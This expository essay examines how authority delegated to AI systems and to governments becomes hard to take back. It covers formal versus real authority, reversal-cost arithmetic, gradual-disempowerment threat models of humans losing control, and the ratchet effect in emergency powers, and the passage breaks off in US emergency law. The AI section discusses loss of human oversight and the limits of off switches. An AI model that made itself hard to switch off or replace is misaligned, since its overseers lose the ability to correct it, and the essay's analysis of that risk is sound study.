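# Delegating decisions to AI systems and the difficulty of taking them back

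## What it means to delegate a decision and to take it back

Delegation means giving one's authority to make a decision to another person, body or system. Governments, armies and companies now delegate many decisions to software, usually to save money or time and sometimes to meet an emergency. They often find the authority hard to take back. Some researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI worry that a society could hand over its decisions one sensible step at a time until it could no longer recover them.

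A benefits office offers an everyday example of delegation. By law, its officials decide who receives housing support. Claims arrive faster than the officials can read them, so the director buys a program that approves or refuses each one. The office is the principal, which grants the authority to decide claims and is entitled to withdraw it. The program is the delegate, which receives that authority. Revocation occurs if the director later withdraws the authority so that officials decide claims again.

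The program is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes an official decision or produces the result that the decision is based on, whether or not it uses machine learning. An AI agent does more, using tools to carry out multi-step tasks without approval of each step. For example, it might write to a claimant for a missing payslip, check the reply against tax records and start the payment.

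### Degrees of delegation

The director can hand over more or less of the decision:

- The program advises. It marks each claim for approval or refusal, and nothing happens until an official signs.
- The program decides unless someone vetoes. Payment starts after five days, say, if no official has stopped it.
- The program decides alone. No official sees the claim unless the claimant appeals.

Inaction has opposite effects under the first two arrangements. If an official is ill for a week, claims that need her signature wait, while claims she could have vetoed go through.

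The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled a similar range for a boss and a subordinate in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. At one end the subordinate needs prior approval, and at the other the boss cannot overrule him at all. In an intermediate case, which they call contingent delegation, the subordinate goes ahead without asking, and the boss can still stop him afterwards, but only at a cost. The boss therefore steps in only when the loss is larger than that cost. If stopping a payment takes 50 pounds' worth of letters and recalculation, a sensible official corrects a 400-pound error and lets a 30-pound error stand. The paper's political example is a president, whose authority a legislature can remove only through impeachment.

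### Formal and real authority

An official who signs every decision on a program's advice may still not control those decisions, so this arrangement may be less safe than it looks. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they attribute the gap between them to information. An official who has studied a claim can compare the program's answer with her own and overrule it. An official who has not studied it has no better answer, and a refusal picked at random would probably do more harm than the program's answer. In the model, approving the recommendation is therefore rational for an uninformed principal, even one who isn't lazy.

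The algebra is short. Let B be what the principal gains from her own best choice, and αB what she can expect from the delegate's preferred choice, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well the two agree. The principal learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, at an effort cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply. The delegate finds an answer with probability e. The principal's expected payoff is

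EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The delegate holds real authority when it has an answer and the principal does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The principal keeps studying cases until the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit, which is proportional to (1 − αe)B.

For illustration, suppose B is 100. Knowing the case herself is then worth 70 to the official if the program is poor (α = 0.6, e = 0.5), but only 14.5 if it is good (α = 0.9, e = 0.95). The better the program, the less reason she has to check it, and the more real authority passes to it. This is efficient as long as the program stays good. But if a software update makes it worse, an official who had good reason to stop checking will be slow to find out.

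Ordinary office conditions also weaken a superior's control. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with many subordinates spreads her attention thinly and loses control over each of them. For example, an official who has to sign 140 proposals in a seven-hour day has three minutes for each. They also show that a superior spends less time checking urgent decisions, and doesn't check at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to companies that take advice from large language models. He argues that a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final signature.

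Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest, as one method, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates hold back because they expect a refusal. With software the count is also ambiguous because an official who overrules the program on one claim in a thousand may have an excellent program or may have stopped checking its decisions.

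The 1997 model applies only partly to software, because its subordinate is a person who cares about perks and a career, and benefits software has no such interests. The part about information still applies, and it is enough to explain how a person who signs whatever the system proposes keeps formal authority but loses real authority.

### Switching off, replacing and returning the decision

Suppose the director learns that the program wrongly refuses people with irregular wages. She could switch it off, buy another supplier's program, or give the decision back to her officials. People easily confuse these acts, but only the last is revocation in the full sense.

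Switching the program off stops further refusals, but it does not settle who will decide tomorrow's claims. If nobody can, the claims pile up and the director comes under pressure to switch it on again. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis of catastrophic AI risk, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that an off switch is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. They argue that it works when people can spot the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If the benefits program has already passed its refusals to a debt-collection system, for example, letters will keep going out to claimants after the program has stopped.

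Buying from another supplier may well fix the fault with irregular wages, but software would still make the decision, and the office would not have chosen the new program's priorities. Park calls this stacked delegation, in which the organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The vendor trains the model toward values such as safety and honesty, the organisation writes prompts and designs workflows, and the staff ask the questions. The organisation can change the prompts and workflows but not the vendor's training.

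Park tested how much that training fixes a model's recommendations. He gave 20 two-option business decisions to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before Meta's value training and one from after it, and varied the circumstances to see whether the recommendations would change. The Llama with value training was much less able to change its recommendation than the one without, and the commercial models were at least as rigid. His formula suggests why better prompts may not help. It measures, in nats, the smallest shift in a model's behaviour that would bring its favoured option down to even odds. A model that favours an option 90% of the time needs a shift of about 0.51 nats, and one that favours it 99% of the time needs about 1.61. The evidence for the commercial models is indirect, because Park could not compare them with versions that lacked value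 training, and he leaves out organisations that run and train their own models. Within those limits, changing supplier replaces one set of fixed priorities with another.

Returning the decision to people takes more than either of these acts. The office needs officials who know the rules, enough of them to handle the caseload, records they can read without the program, and a procedure that lets them sign. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may keep legal authority and physical access to the machine but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They propose testing "whether delegation remains reversible in practice", since a nominal right to withdraw it is little evidence that the organisation can do so.

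### When revocation is worth its cost

Reversal cost is everything it takes to do without the delegate, including rebuilding staff, skills, software and legal arrangements. One simple rule, offered as an illustration rather than a finding, is to revoke the delegation when the net harm of continuing exceeds the reversal cost. Net harm is the damage the system will do from now on minus the benefits it will bring, measured in the same units as the reversal cost.

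Suppose the reversal cost is 5 on the day the office installs the program and rises by 8 a year as experienced staff leave. Suppose also that continuing would do a net harm of 30.

| Years since installation | Reversal cost | Revoke if the net harm is 30? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 13 | Yes |
| 2 | 21 | Yes |
| 3 | 29 | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 37 | No |

The program is just as harmful in year 4 as in year 2, but by year 4 the office has lost the means to do the work itself, so a director who applies the rule correctly will keep a system she would have removed two years earlier. The date on which someone discovers the harm therefore matters as much as its size, and so does the yearly rise in the cost of revocation. If the office kept some officials in practice by having them decide a share of claims by hand, and the cost rose by only 2 a year, it would be 13 in year 4 and revocation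 would still make sense. But keeping those officials costs money every year, and the office may have bought the program to save on staff.

The arithmetic leaves out politics. Scholars of government describe a ratchet effect, in which a power or budget grows in a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back. The people who gain from an arrangement will also defend it, whatever the sums show. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the director knows the net harm, which she may not.

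### The claim about catastrophic risk

The worry that people will learn too late what a machine has done is older than the AI industry. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described it in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people must always be able to interfere with a machine they made. He argued that machines act faster than people do, and that people may come to understand what a machine has done only long after it has finished, too late for their criticism to matter. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch may likewise not know that he should use it. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory set to maximum output,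 whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

More recent authors focus on dependence. In the terms of the rule above, Wiener feared that people would not see the harm in time, and these authors fear that the reversal cost will outgrow any harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen. Firms that let AI guide their decisions outpace firms that do not. Once AI-managed operations set the tempo, keeping up takes still more AI. People lose the skills they would need to take command again, and essential infrastructure becomes as hard to switch off as a power grid. Armed forces also adopt the technology, since a force without it would be outmatched. In this account, people lose control without any machine seizing it, through a series of small decisions that each save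 time or money.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed version of the claim. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to ensure its citizens are represented. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when companies use wealth from automation to shape the laws that might have restrained it. At the end of this process people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever sought power. They also explain why delegation would become harder to reverse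 early on. Once people expect a task to be automated, they stop training for it, so the skill starts to disappear before AI takes over the task.

This argument depends on a forecast that AI will differ from earlier technology. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through every previous wave of automation. But they argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move to harder ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption these scenarios all make, openly or not.

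Sienicki and Sienicki divide the claim into four steps, each of which needs its own evidence: authority passes to AI systems, people lose meaningful influence, realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Delegation alone establishes only the first step, because people may keep the right to decide, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They argue that dependence weakens control but that the outcome is "not inevitable", because independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures all make interruption less disruptive. The same measures slow the yearly rise in the benefits office.

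Expert surveys do not settle how likely delegation is to cause a loss that nobody can reverse. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the panel gave each kind more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards in place. But a financial loss above 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a country can recover from that.

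### The scale of current plans

The United Arab Emirates has announced one of the largest official programmes of delegation to AI so far. On 23 April 2026, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that AI agents would run half of the country's government sectors, services and operations within two years (Khaleej Times, *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI*, 2026). "AI is no longer a tool," he said. "It analyses, decides, executes". According to the government's account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the aims are lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services, and officials will redesign policies and procedures around what AI can do. A notice of 12 May, the Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), refers to "autonomous execution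 and decision-making", which goes well beyond advice.

These are targets, and an announcement does not show how many decisions the agents will make. But the government will assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI tools and redesign their work around them, according to News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026). A ministry that wants a good mark for speed has a reason to hand decisions over early, and less reason to keep a second set of trained officials and written procedures in case it needs to take those decisions back.

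## Why government powers outlast the crises that created them

Governments were keeping emergency powers after emergencies ended long before they could delegate decisions to software. Economists have studied this pattern since the 1960s, mostly through the budgets of rich countries. Many of them work in public choice, the branch of economics that assumes officials, lobbyists and voters pursue their own interests in politics as they do in a market. They give several reasons why a power is easier to grant than to withdraw, each involving different people who obstruct the withdrawal.

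### The ratchet hypothesis

British public spending rose in steps during the first half of the twentieth century, one at each world war. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman offered an explanation in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). In peacetime, spending is limited by the taxes voters think are bearable, but in a war they accept much higher taxes. According to the summary in *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024), people then get used to the new taxes and want to keep the services that came with the crisis. Money that the armed forces no longer need goes to civilian programmes. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

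The American economic historian Robert Higgs carried the idea from budgets to powers. Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), follows the United States government from the depression of the 1890s to the 1980s. He had set out the model behind the book two years earlier. Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, divides each episode into five stages:

- Normal times. The government grows slowly.
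- Expansion. A war or depression begins, and the government grows suddenly.
- Maturity. It keeps its new size while the crisis lasts.
- Retrenchment. The crisis passes, and the government gives up part of what it took.
- Normal times again. Growth resumes from a higher level.

Governments sometimes give back only part of the power they take in a crisis. The US federal government took over the railways during the First World War and returned them in 1920, but that same year Congress created the Railroad Labor Board to mediate disputes between the railways and their workers.

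If a government shrinks only part of the way back after a crisis, the increase is not necessarily permanent. Suppose a government's size stands at 100 and grows by 2% a year. A six-year crisis takes it to 200, and afterwards it shrinks to 130. Without the crisis it would have reached about 113. If growth resumes at 2%, the government stays about 15% larger than it would have been, indefinitely. If growth resumes at only 1%, the government is back to the size it would have been without the crisis in about 15 years, so the crisis has not made it permanently larger. This is why Higgs calls his assumption about growth after the crisis critical. He does not claim that crises explain all growth, and in his model government grows in quiet years too.

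He also insists that spending is only one measure of a government's growth. In an entry on the growth of government for Econlib, an online economics library, he distinguishes a government's size from its scope, the number of matters it tries to control, and its power, the ability to use coercion effectively. The three can diverge for years. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately expanded the American government's scope and power, but the pensions did not greatly affect federal spending until two decades later.

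### Why a crisis brings new powers

A war requires more soldiers and steel. Higgs points out that a government could buy them with tax money, as it does in peacetime, and so spend more without gaining any new kind of authority. He therefore asks why governments at war conscript people, fix prices and requisition materials instead.

His answer is that these methods hide the cost. Suppose an army needs a million recruits who would each volunteer for 30,000 a year. Hiring them costs 30 billion, and taxpayers can see the bill. If the government conscripts them at 10,000 each, the budget shows 10 billion, and the recruits bear the other 20 billion in lost earnings and unwanted risk. Support for a war falls as its visible cost rises, so the officials running it have a strong incentive to conscript. Even unselfish officials who sincerely believe in the war have this reason to hide its cost.

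Officials also have more freedom than usual in a crisis, because people want action at once and few outsiders know enough to judge a plan. Higgs quotes the lawyer Felix Frankfurter, who complained in 1932 that people treated any plea to deliberate over emergency measures as obstruction.

Higgs accepts that some wars may cost more than a government could raise in taxes. In that case, he argues, the government wants the war more than its citizens do. This inference is weak, because a citizen may want the country defended and still prefer that somebody else pay or fight.

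### Control over gold

One of Higgs's examples is a power that Congress delegated to the president. In the depression of the 1890s, Grover Cleveland's administration lost much political support by keeping the dollar convertible into gold. In 1917, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president regulate or forbid dealings in gold and foreign currency. Woodrow Wilson used it to stop all gold exports except those that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve licensed.

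The provision remained law after the war. On 6 March 1933, Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close the country's banks. The closure was the first of several measures that took the United States off the gold standard by 1934.

Federal spending figures from between the wars would not show this, because an unused power costs almost nothing to keep. Budget committees therefore had no reason to review it either. The episode supports Higgs's view that studying spending alone misses part of the ratchet. He also suggests that the wartime controls had made influential people more willing to accept the measures of 1933, but he offers this as a hypothesis for historians to test in the private papers and congressional debates of the time.

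### What people learn from living under new powers

Higgs attributes government's incomplete retreat after a crisis to ideology, meaning people's beliefs about what government can and should do. He compares these beliefs to technology. A factory that uses a technique gets better at it, which gives it a reason to use the technique more. Similarly, officials who ration rubber or fix prices learn to do it more smoothly, while nobody learns how to make the suspended market work better. Citizens see that elections still take place and churches stay open, so they stop believing those who warned that controls would end in tyranny. Some people build careers under the controls and come to think well of them.

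The argument also explains why some crises add few lasting government powers. Higgs's contrasting case is the severe depression of the 1890s, when leaders thought the government should stay out of the economy. The F. A. Hayek Program at George Mason University's Mercatus Center also stresses in its account of his work that a crisis alone is not enough to expand government, because the prevailing ideas may hold government back or let it grow.

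The self-interest of agencies and their clients can explain why a budget survives. Higgs wanted his theory to include other causes because self-interest cannot easily explain why judges, who have no agency to enlarge, change their reading of a constitution. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, an emergency law that in effect raised railway workers' wages. In 1934 Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes drew on that ruling when the court let Minnesota suspend mortgage foreclosures.

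Ideology cannot be observed directly, which is a weakness in Higgs's account. He concedes that in statistical work it will tend to appear as a residual, whatever self-interest fails to explain, and he looks for separate evidence in the rhetoric of opinion leaders. The institutional economist Warren Samuels objected to the account's premises. He argued that Higgs's own ideology led him to misjudge how far law already directs economic life. Before the 1930s, for example, an American employer could generally dismiss a worker for joining a union, and afterwards federal law protected the worker. Higgs counts this as an expansion of government, but on Samuels's view of law, the state had already been backing employers and began to back workers. A reader who agrees with Samuels can still accept that crises change laws permanently, but will be slower to conclude that those changes add up to a larger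 government.

### Officials who know what the work costs

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, focused on the self-interest of senior officials. A larger budget brings a bureau chief more staff, prestige and influence. The chief also knows what the bureau's work costs, while the legislature knows only what it would pay for a given amount of work. The bureau can therefore offer a single package that the legislature must accept or go without.

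Suppose Q factory inspections are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature, and each costs 60. The legislature would do best with 20 inspections, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200. But the bureau offers only 40 inspections for 2,400, or none. Since 40 inspections are worth exactly 2,400, the legislature has no reason to refuse, and it ends up with a bureau twice the size it would have chosen if it could buy any number of inspections at cost.

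After a crisis, legislators' ignorance of a wartime agency's work protects whatever the agency has gained, because those who want to cut it back have to ask it which of its offices matter. *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (Hanke and Higgs, 2001) reports that during the Second World War even the Department of the Interior claimed to be doing "essential war work" and asked for more money and staff. The paper's example of a body that outlived its purpose is the International Monetary Fund, which was founded to support fixed exchange rates. That system began to collapse in 1971, yet the fund's lending more than doubled in real terms between 1970 and 1975 because the oil crisis had given it new borrowers. Borrowing countries also wanted the loans, so the growth does not prove that the fund's officials sought it.

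Niskanen later narrowed his claim to say that officials seek the discretionary part of a budget, which is the money left over after they do the required work as cheaply as possible. His model also depends on the agency offering the legislature a single package of work and funding to accept or reject. A legislature is in a much stronger position if it commissions its own audits or can give the work to a competing agency.

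### Small groups with a lot to lose

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) focuses on the people who receive the benefits rather than on officials. Suppose a crop subsidy costs 100 million taxpayers $2 a year each and pays 20,000 growers $10,000 each. An afternoon spent writing to a legislator is worth more to a taxpayer than the $2 she might save, but a grower has good reason to pay a lobbyist. Growers may be tempted to let their neighbours pay, but members of a small group can see who has not contributed, and an association can reserve some services for members.

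Farm support in the United States is a good example of this. Hanke and Higgs report that farm lobbies had sought subsidies for decades before they won the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, whose title described it as a way to relieve an economic emergency. The Supreme Court struck down central parts of the act in 1936, and Congress passed a replacement two years later. Almost 70 years after the original act, Hanke and Higgs found that the payments continued and that more groups, including conservationists and nutritionists, had a stake in the policy. The Depression gave farmers a chance to act on interests they had long held, and Olson's logic explains why the subsidies stayed.

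Higgs doubts that this explanation accounts for everything. An ambitious politician can become known by exposing such subsidies, as Senator William Proxmire did with his Golden Fleece awards for wasteful spending. When no politician attacks a widely known subsidy, Higgs suspects that most voters do not much mind it. They may feel that everyone gets something from the government and that farmers should get their share.

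### The transitional gains trap

Some people defend a privilege that earns them nothing unusual. Gordon Tullock explained why in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), with the taxi licence as a standard example. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis during a wartime fuel shortage, and each licence then yields 10,000 a year above the cost of running a cab. At an interest rate of 5%, a buyer will pay

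10,000 ÷ 0.05 = 200,000

for a licence that seems likely to last for ever. The first holder, who got it free, can sell it and retire with the whole gain. The buyer has put 200,000 into the licence and earns 10,000 a year on it, the same 5% that the money would have earned elsewhere. If the city now abolishes the limit, the buyer loses 200,000.

Passengers still pay the higher fares, and the person who profited may have left the trade decades ago. Abolition would punish buyers who paid a fair price for a lawful asset. They have a grievance as well as a financial interest, and other voters are likely to sympathise. The city could compensate the owners, but taxpayers would have to pay 200,000 for each licence.

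The size of the trap depends on how long people expect the privilege to last. If everyone had known from the start that the licences would expire after ten years, a new one would have sold for about 77,000. With a year left, it would be worth about 9,500, so its owner would have little left to defend. A sunset clause, under which a power expires unless lawmakers renew it, has this effect only if buyers believe the power will expire on schedule.

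### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that a power can survive without any lobby at all. Suppose 100 people vote on whether to end an emergency power. Forty know that they would gain. Of the other 60, 15 would gain 5 each and 45 would lose 2 each, but nobody can say in advance who belongs to which group. Each of the 60 therefore expects

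(15 × 5 − 45 × 2) ÷ 60 = −0.25.

All 60 vote to keep the power, and it survives by 60 votes to 40, although ending it would leave 55 people better off. The 60 are voting sensibly in their own interest, given what they know. They would vote this way even if they weren't afraid of risk, because each of them would lose on average if the power ended.

If the government ends the power anyway, people find out whether they gained or lost, and 55 of the 100 would then vote against bringing it back. Fernandez and Rodrik were writing about trade reform. Governments in countries such as South Korea and Chile imposed it over opposition, and it kept its support afterwards.

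The 40 certain winners could promise to compensate everyone else. The compensation would be small, because the expected losses total only 15, but once the power had ended, a majority of 55 would have no reason to keep the promise. A local trial might work better. If the 15 hidden winners learned from it that they would gain, they would change sides and the vote would be 55 to 45 for ending the power.

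The same uncertainty makes voters reluctant to create a power in quiet times. In a crisis, the government acts before anyone holds a careful vote. Once the crisis is over, the new power is part of the existing arrangement, and voters' caution makes them reluctant to remove it.

### Statistical tests

Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori (2016), in *The Political Economy of Redistribution in the U.S.*, tested for a ratchet in federal transfers, such as pensions and veterans' benefits. Transfers stood at 2% of American GDP in 1940, fell below 1% in 1943 and settled at around 5% or more after the war. Using annual data from 1929 onward, they estimated that decreases in defence spending raised transfers, while increases had no clear effect. The combined effect over 1940–1950 was to raise transfers by almost 4% of GDP. They found no ratchet when the data start in 1952, so the evidence comes from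 a single war.

Their explanation adds another way for a temporary measure to last. They imagine a wealthy legislator who controls what Congress votes on and a poorer typical voter who must approve it. In a simplified example, the legislator wants taxes at 5% of GDP and the voter wants 15%. Before the war, taxes are at 7% and stay there because the legislator blocks any increase and the voter rejects any cut. The war raises taxes to 20%, higher than either wants. The legislator can now propose a cut to just over 10%, and the voter will accept because that is slightly closer to 15% than 20% is. Taxes therefore fall after the war but remain well above 7%. Both people pursue their own interests throughout, but the outcome changes because failing to agree would now leave taxes at 20% instead of 7%. The war also left the government better at collecting taxes.

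Granese and colleagues reran the test on data for 1931–2002 and allowed the effect to differ between years of strong and weak economic growth. They found no ratchet in the full sample, and found one only when they left out the worst of the Depression. In that shorter sample, the ratchet appeared in years of strong growth and the pattern reversed in years of weak growth. Their paper is unpublished, but it suggests that post-war prosperity caused some of the effect that Beetsma and colleagues attribute to the war. Data on total federal spending going back to 1800 seem to show ratchets at the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. But only those of the First World War and the Depression stand out after adjusting for war-related costs and for the tendency of each year's budget to follow the last. Both occurred close to a general change in the growth rate of federal spending early in the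 twentieth century, and that change may be what most needs explaining.

Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. Durevall and Henrekson (2011), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long–Run Government Expenditure*, used Swedish and British data from the early nineteenth century onwards to test whether spending adjusts differently upward than downward, as a ratchet implies. They found some evidence of this in Britain, mainly after 1945, and concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of growth in government. The main rival theory, Wagner's law, holds that government's share of the economy rises as a country gets richer. It fitted the data only from about 1860 to the mid-1970s, when both countries were building public schools and health services.

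Bjørnskov and Rode (2016), in *And Yet It Grows*, studied regulation as well as spending in 68 countries between 1975 and 2010 and reported clear evidence of ratchets in every policy area they examined. The published version, *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019), covers 69 countries up to 2015 and reports only "some evidence". Growth crises led to larger increases in government size and regulation under left-wing governments, and some of those policies then tended to stay whichever party governed next. Shrinking the public sector seemed possible, but on average later governments did not clearly do so in response to crisis measures.

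Bjørnskov and Rode also note that a crisis can lead to deregulation. In 1991, for example, when India nearly ran out of foreign currency, its government abolished industrial licensing for most industries. Tullock expected the holders of such licences to defend them. Whether a crisis creates new controls or removes old ones seems to depend a good deal on who holds office at the time and what they believe.

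### Sweden

Sweden fought in neither world war and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest governments in the rich world. The economist Tyler Cowen used the case to argue that most of the growth in government would have happened without war. The figures below show government spending as a percentage of GDP. They come from work by Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht, which Higgs reproduces in his Econlib entry.

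| Year | Sweden | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| 1920 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 12.1 |
| 1937 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 19.7 |
| 1960 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| 1980 | 60.1 | 43.0 | 31.4 |

World wars do not explain all of the growth in government spending. Britain's spending doubled as a share of GDP between 1913 and 1920, while neutral Sweden's hardly changed, which looks like a wartime ratchet. But Sweden had almost caught up with Britain by 1960, and its share then rose another 29 percentage points in two decades of peace.

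The economist Bryan Caplan had once found Cowen's objection decisive, but he changed his mind when he looked at the yearly data. In a 2014 post for Econlib, he pointed out that although Sweden was neutral in the Second World War, government's share of its economy rose by 25 percentage points during the war, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen replied in the comments that this weakened Higgs's argument further, because Sweden had been through a crisis on that scale and then returned to its earlier trend. Caplan answered that the trend had steepened in the 1930s and that spending did not fall all the way back after 1945. Another reader noted that the result depends on where the trend line starts.

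Higgs joined the exchange to complain that it had little to do with what he had claimed. He answers more fully in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, where he objects that economists keep testing his idea on spending alone. He says they miss effects such as the influence of the generation of Americans who served in the War Department and the intelligence services during the Second World War. These people returned to their law offices and universities with contacts and a taste for power, and they shaped foreign policy for decades. He says no econometrician could find such a legacy in a series of figures.

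This is a fair reply to Cowen on one point, since a test on spending could never have detected the gold provision of 1917. It also makes the hypothesis much harder to refute, because a taste for power, unlike statutes and court rulings, leaves no record that anyone can check. Cowen himself attributes big government partly to technology. In *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (2021), he argues that very large organisations became possible only in the late nineteenth century, when communications and methods of coordination had improved enough to run them. That would help to explain why governments grew in both neutral and warring countries, though not why they grew in steps.

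### Two states that alarm each other

In all these accounts the crisis eventually ends, and the retreat can begin. A 2025 symposium in *The Independent Review* considered what happens when it does not. The Independent Institute, where Higgs was a senior fellow, publishes the journal, so the contributors were building on his theory rather than testing it. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces the four papers. One argues that American support for Covid-19 vaccine production outlasted the emergency because the partnerships between agencies and companies survived. Another describes how people who profit from crisis measures build moral arguments for keeping them.

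Yonk and Stamm propose a ratchet between two countries and apply it to the United States and China since the 1970s. When one government expands its powers or its intervention abroad, the other treats this as a crisis and responds with an expansion of its own, which alarms the first. Officials on each side can believe they are only defending themselves, and any who want a larger budget can point to a real rival.

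The growth resembles an arms race. Suppose each state responds to any expansion by the other with one 80% as large. If the first state grows by 10, the second grows by 8, the first then adds 6.4, and so on until the first has grown by about 28 and the second by about 22. If each matched the other's expansion in full, the growth would never stop. Neither state gets a quiet period in which to shrink, and Hall and Yonk report that the resulting ratchet is more persistent and more intense than the original version.

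However, a government can cut back even while it faces a rival. Another paper in the symposium, by Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall, applies the ratchet to American nuclear weapons, which the government built out of fear of Nazi Germany and then multiplied out of fear of the Soviet Union. The United States began to reduce its stockpile in the mid-1960s, while the Soviet stockpile was still growing.

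## Emergency declarations and expiry dates in United States law

In 1973, a Senate special committee found four national emergencies still in force: the bank emergency that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in March 1933, one that Harry Truman had declared, and two of Richard Nixon's, as Becky Little recounts for the History Channel's website. Congress was also learning about Watergate and the bombing of Cambodia, and in 1976 it passed the National Emergencies Act. The act ended the four old emergencies and set rules for ending later ones. Congress meant it to prevent the kind of ratchet that Higgs later described, and parts of it worked.

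### Renewal by notice

Under the act, a president declares an emergency by proclamation and must specify which laws he intends to use. The declaration gives him powers that Congress has written into other statutes. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* reports that Elizabeth Goitein and her colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, have listed about 150 of these powers, most of which need no further approval from Congress. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The act also required both houses to consider every six months whether each emergency should end, but neither house voted on ending one until 2019.

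Renewing a national emergency takes one short notice a year. In March 2026 Donald Trump extended an emergency over Iran that Bill Clinton had declared in 1995 (White House, 2026). The notice lists Iran's missiles and its support for terrorism and states that the emergency "must continue in effect". It also distinguishes this emergency from a separate one over Iran that dates from 1979.

That 1979 emergency is the oldest still in force. Jimmy Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, ten days after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, and every president since has renewed it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Of these, 47 were still in force: 44 that had been renewed at least once and three that were less than a year old. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives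 48, and the exact total depends on how one counts a few recent declarations with no recorded renewal. Fifteen of the 47 date from before 2010, and the median age is about 11 years.

A long-lasting emergency is not necessarily an abuse of power. Most of these emergencies support sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block property and transactions in response to a foreign threat. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* notes that Congress has told presidents many times to use the act for sanctions. In these cases, "emergency" is little more than the legal label for a policy that both branches support.

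The Iraq emergency of 2003 is harder to defend on those grounds. George W. Bush declared it to protect Iraq's oil revenue from lawsuits, and three months later he based further sanctions on it. Barack Obama ended the original protections in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. A declaration is harder to end once other measures depend on it, because the president must first find another legal basis for them.

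The one-year limit ends emergencies that no president wants to keep. Obama's 2009 swine flu declaration, for example, lapsed because he never renewed it. But the limit does little to restrain a president who finds an emergency power useful, because the president decides whether to renew the declaration.

### How Congress lost its own vote

The 1976 act also let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which requires a majority in both houses but not the president's signature. This was a legislative veto, a device Congress had written into nearly 200 laws so that it could delegate a power and still overrule particular uses of it.

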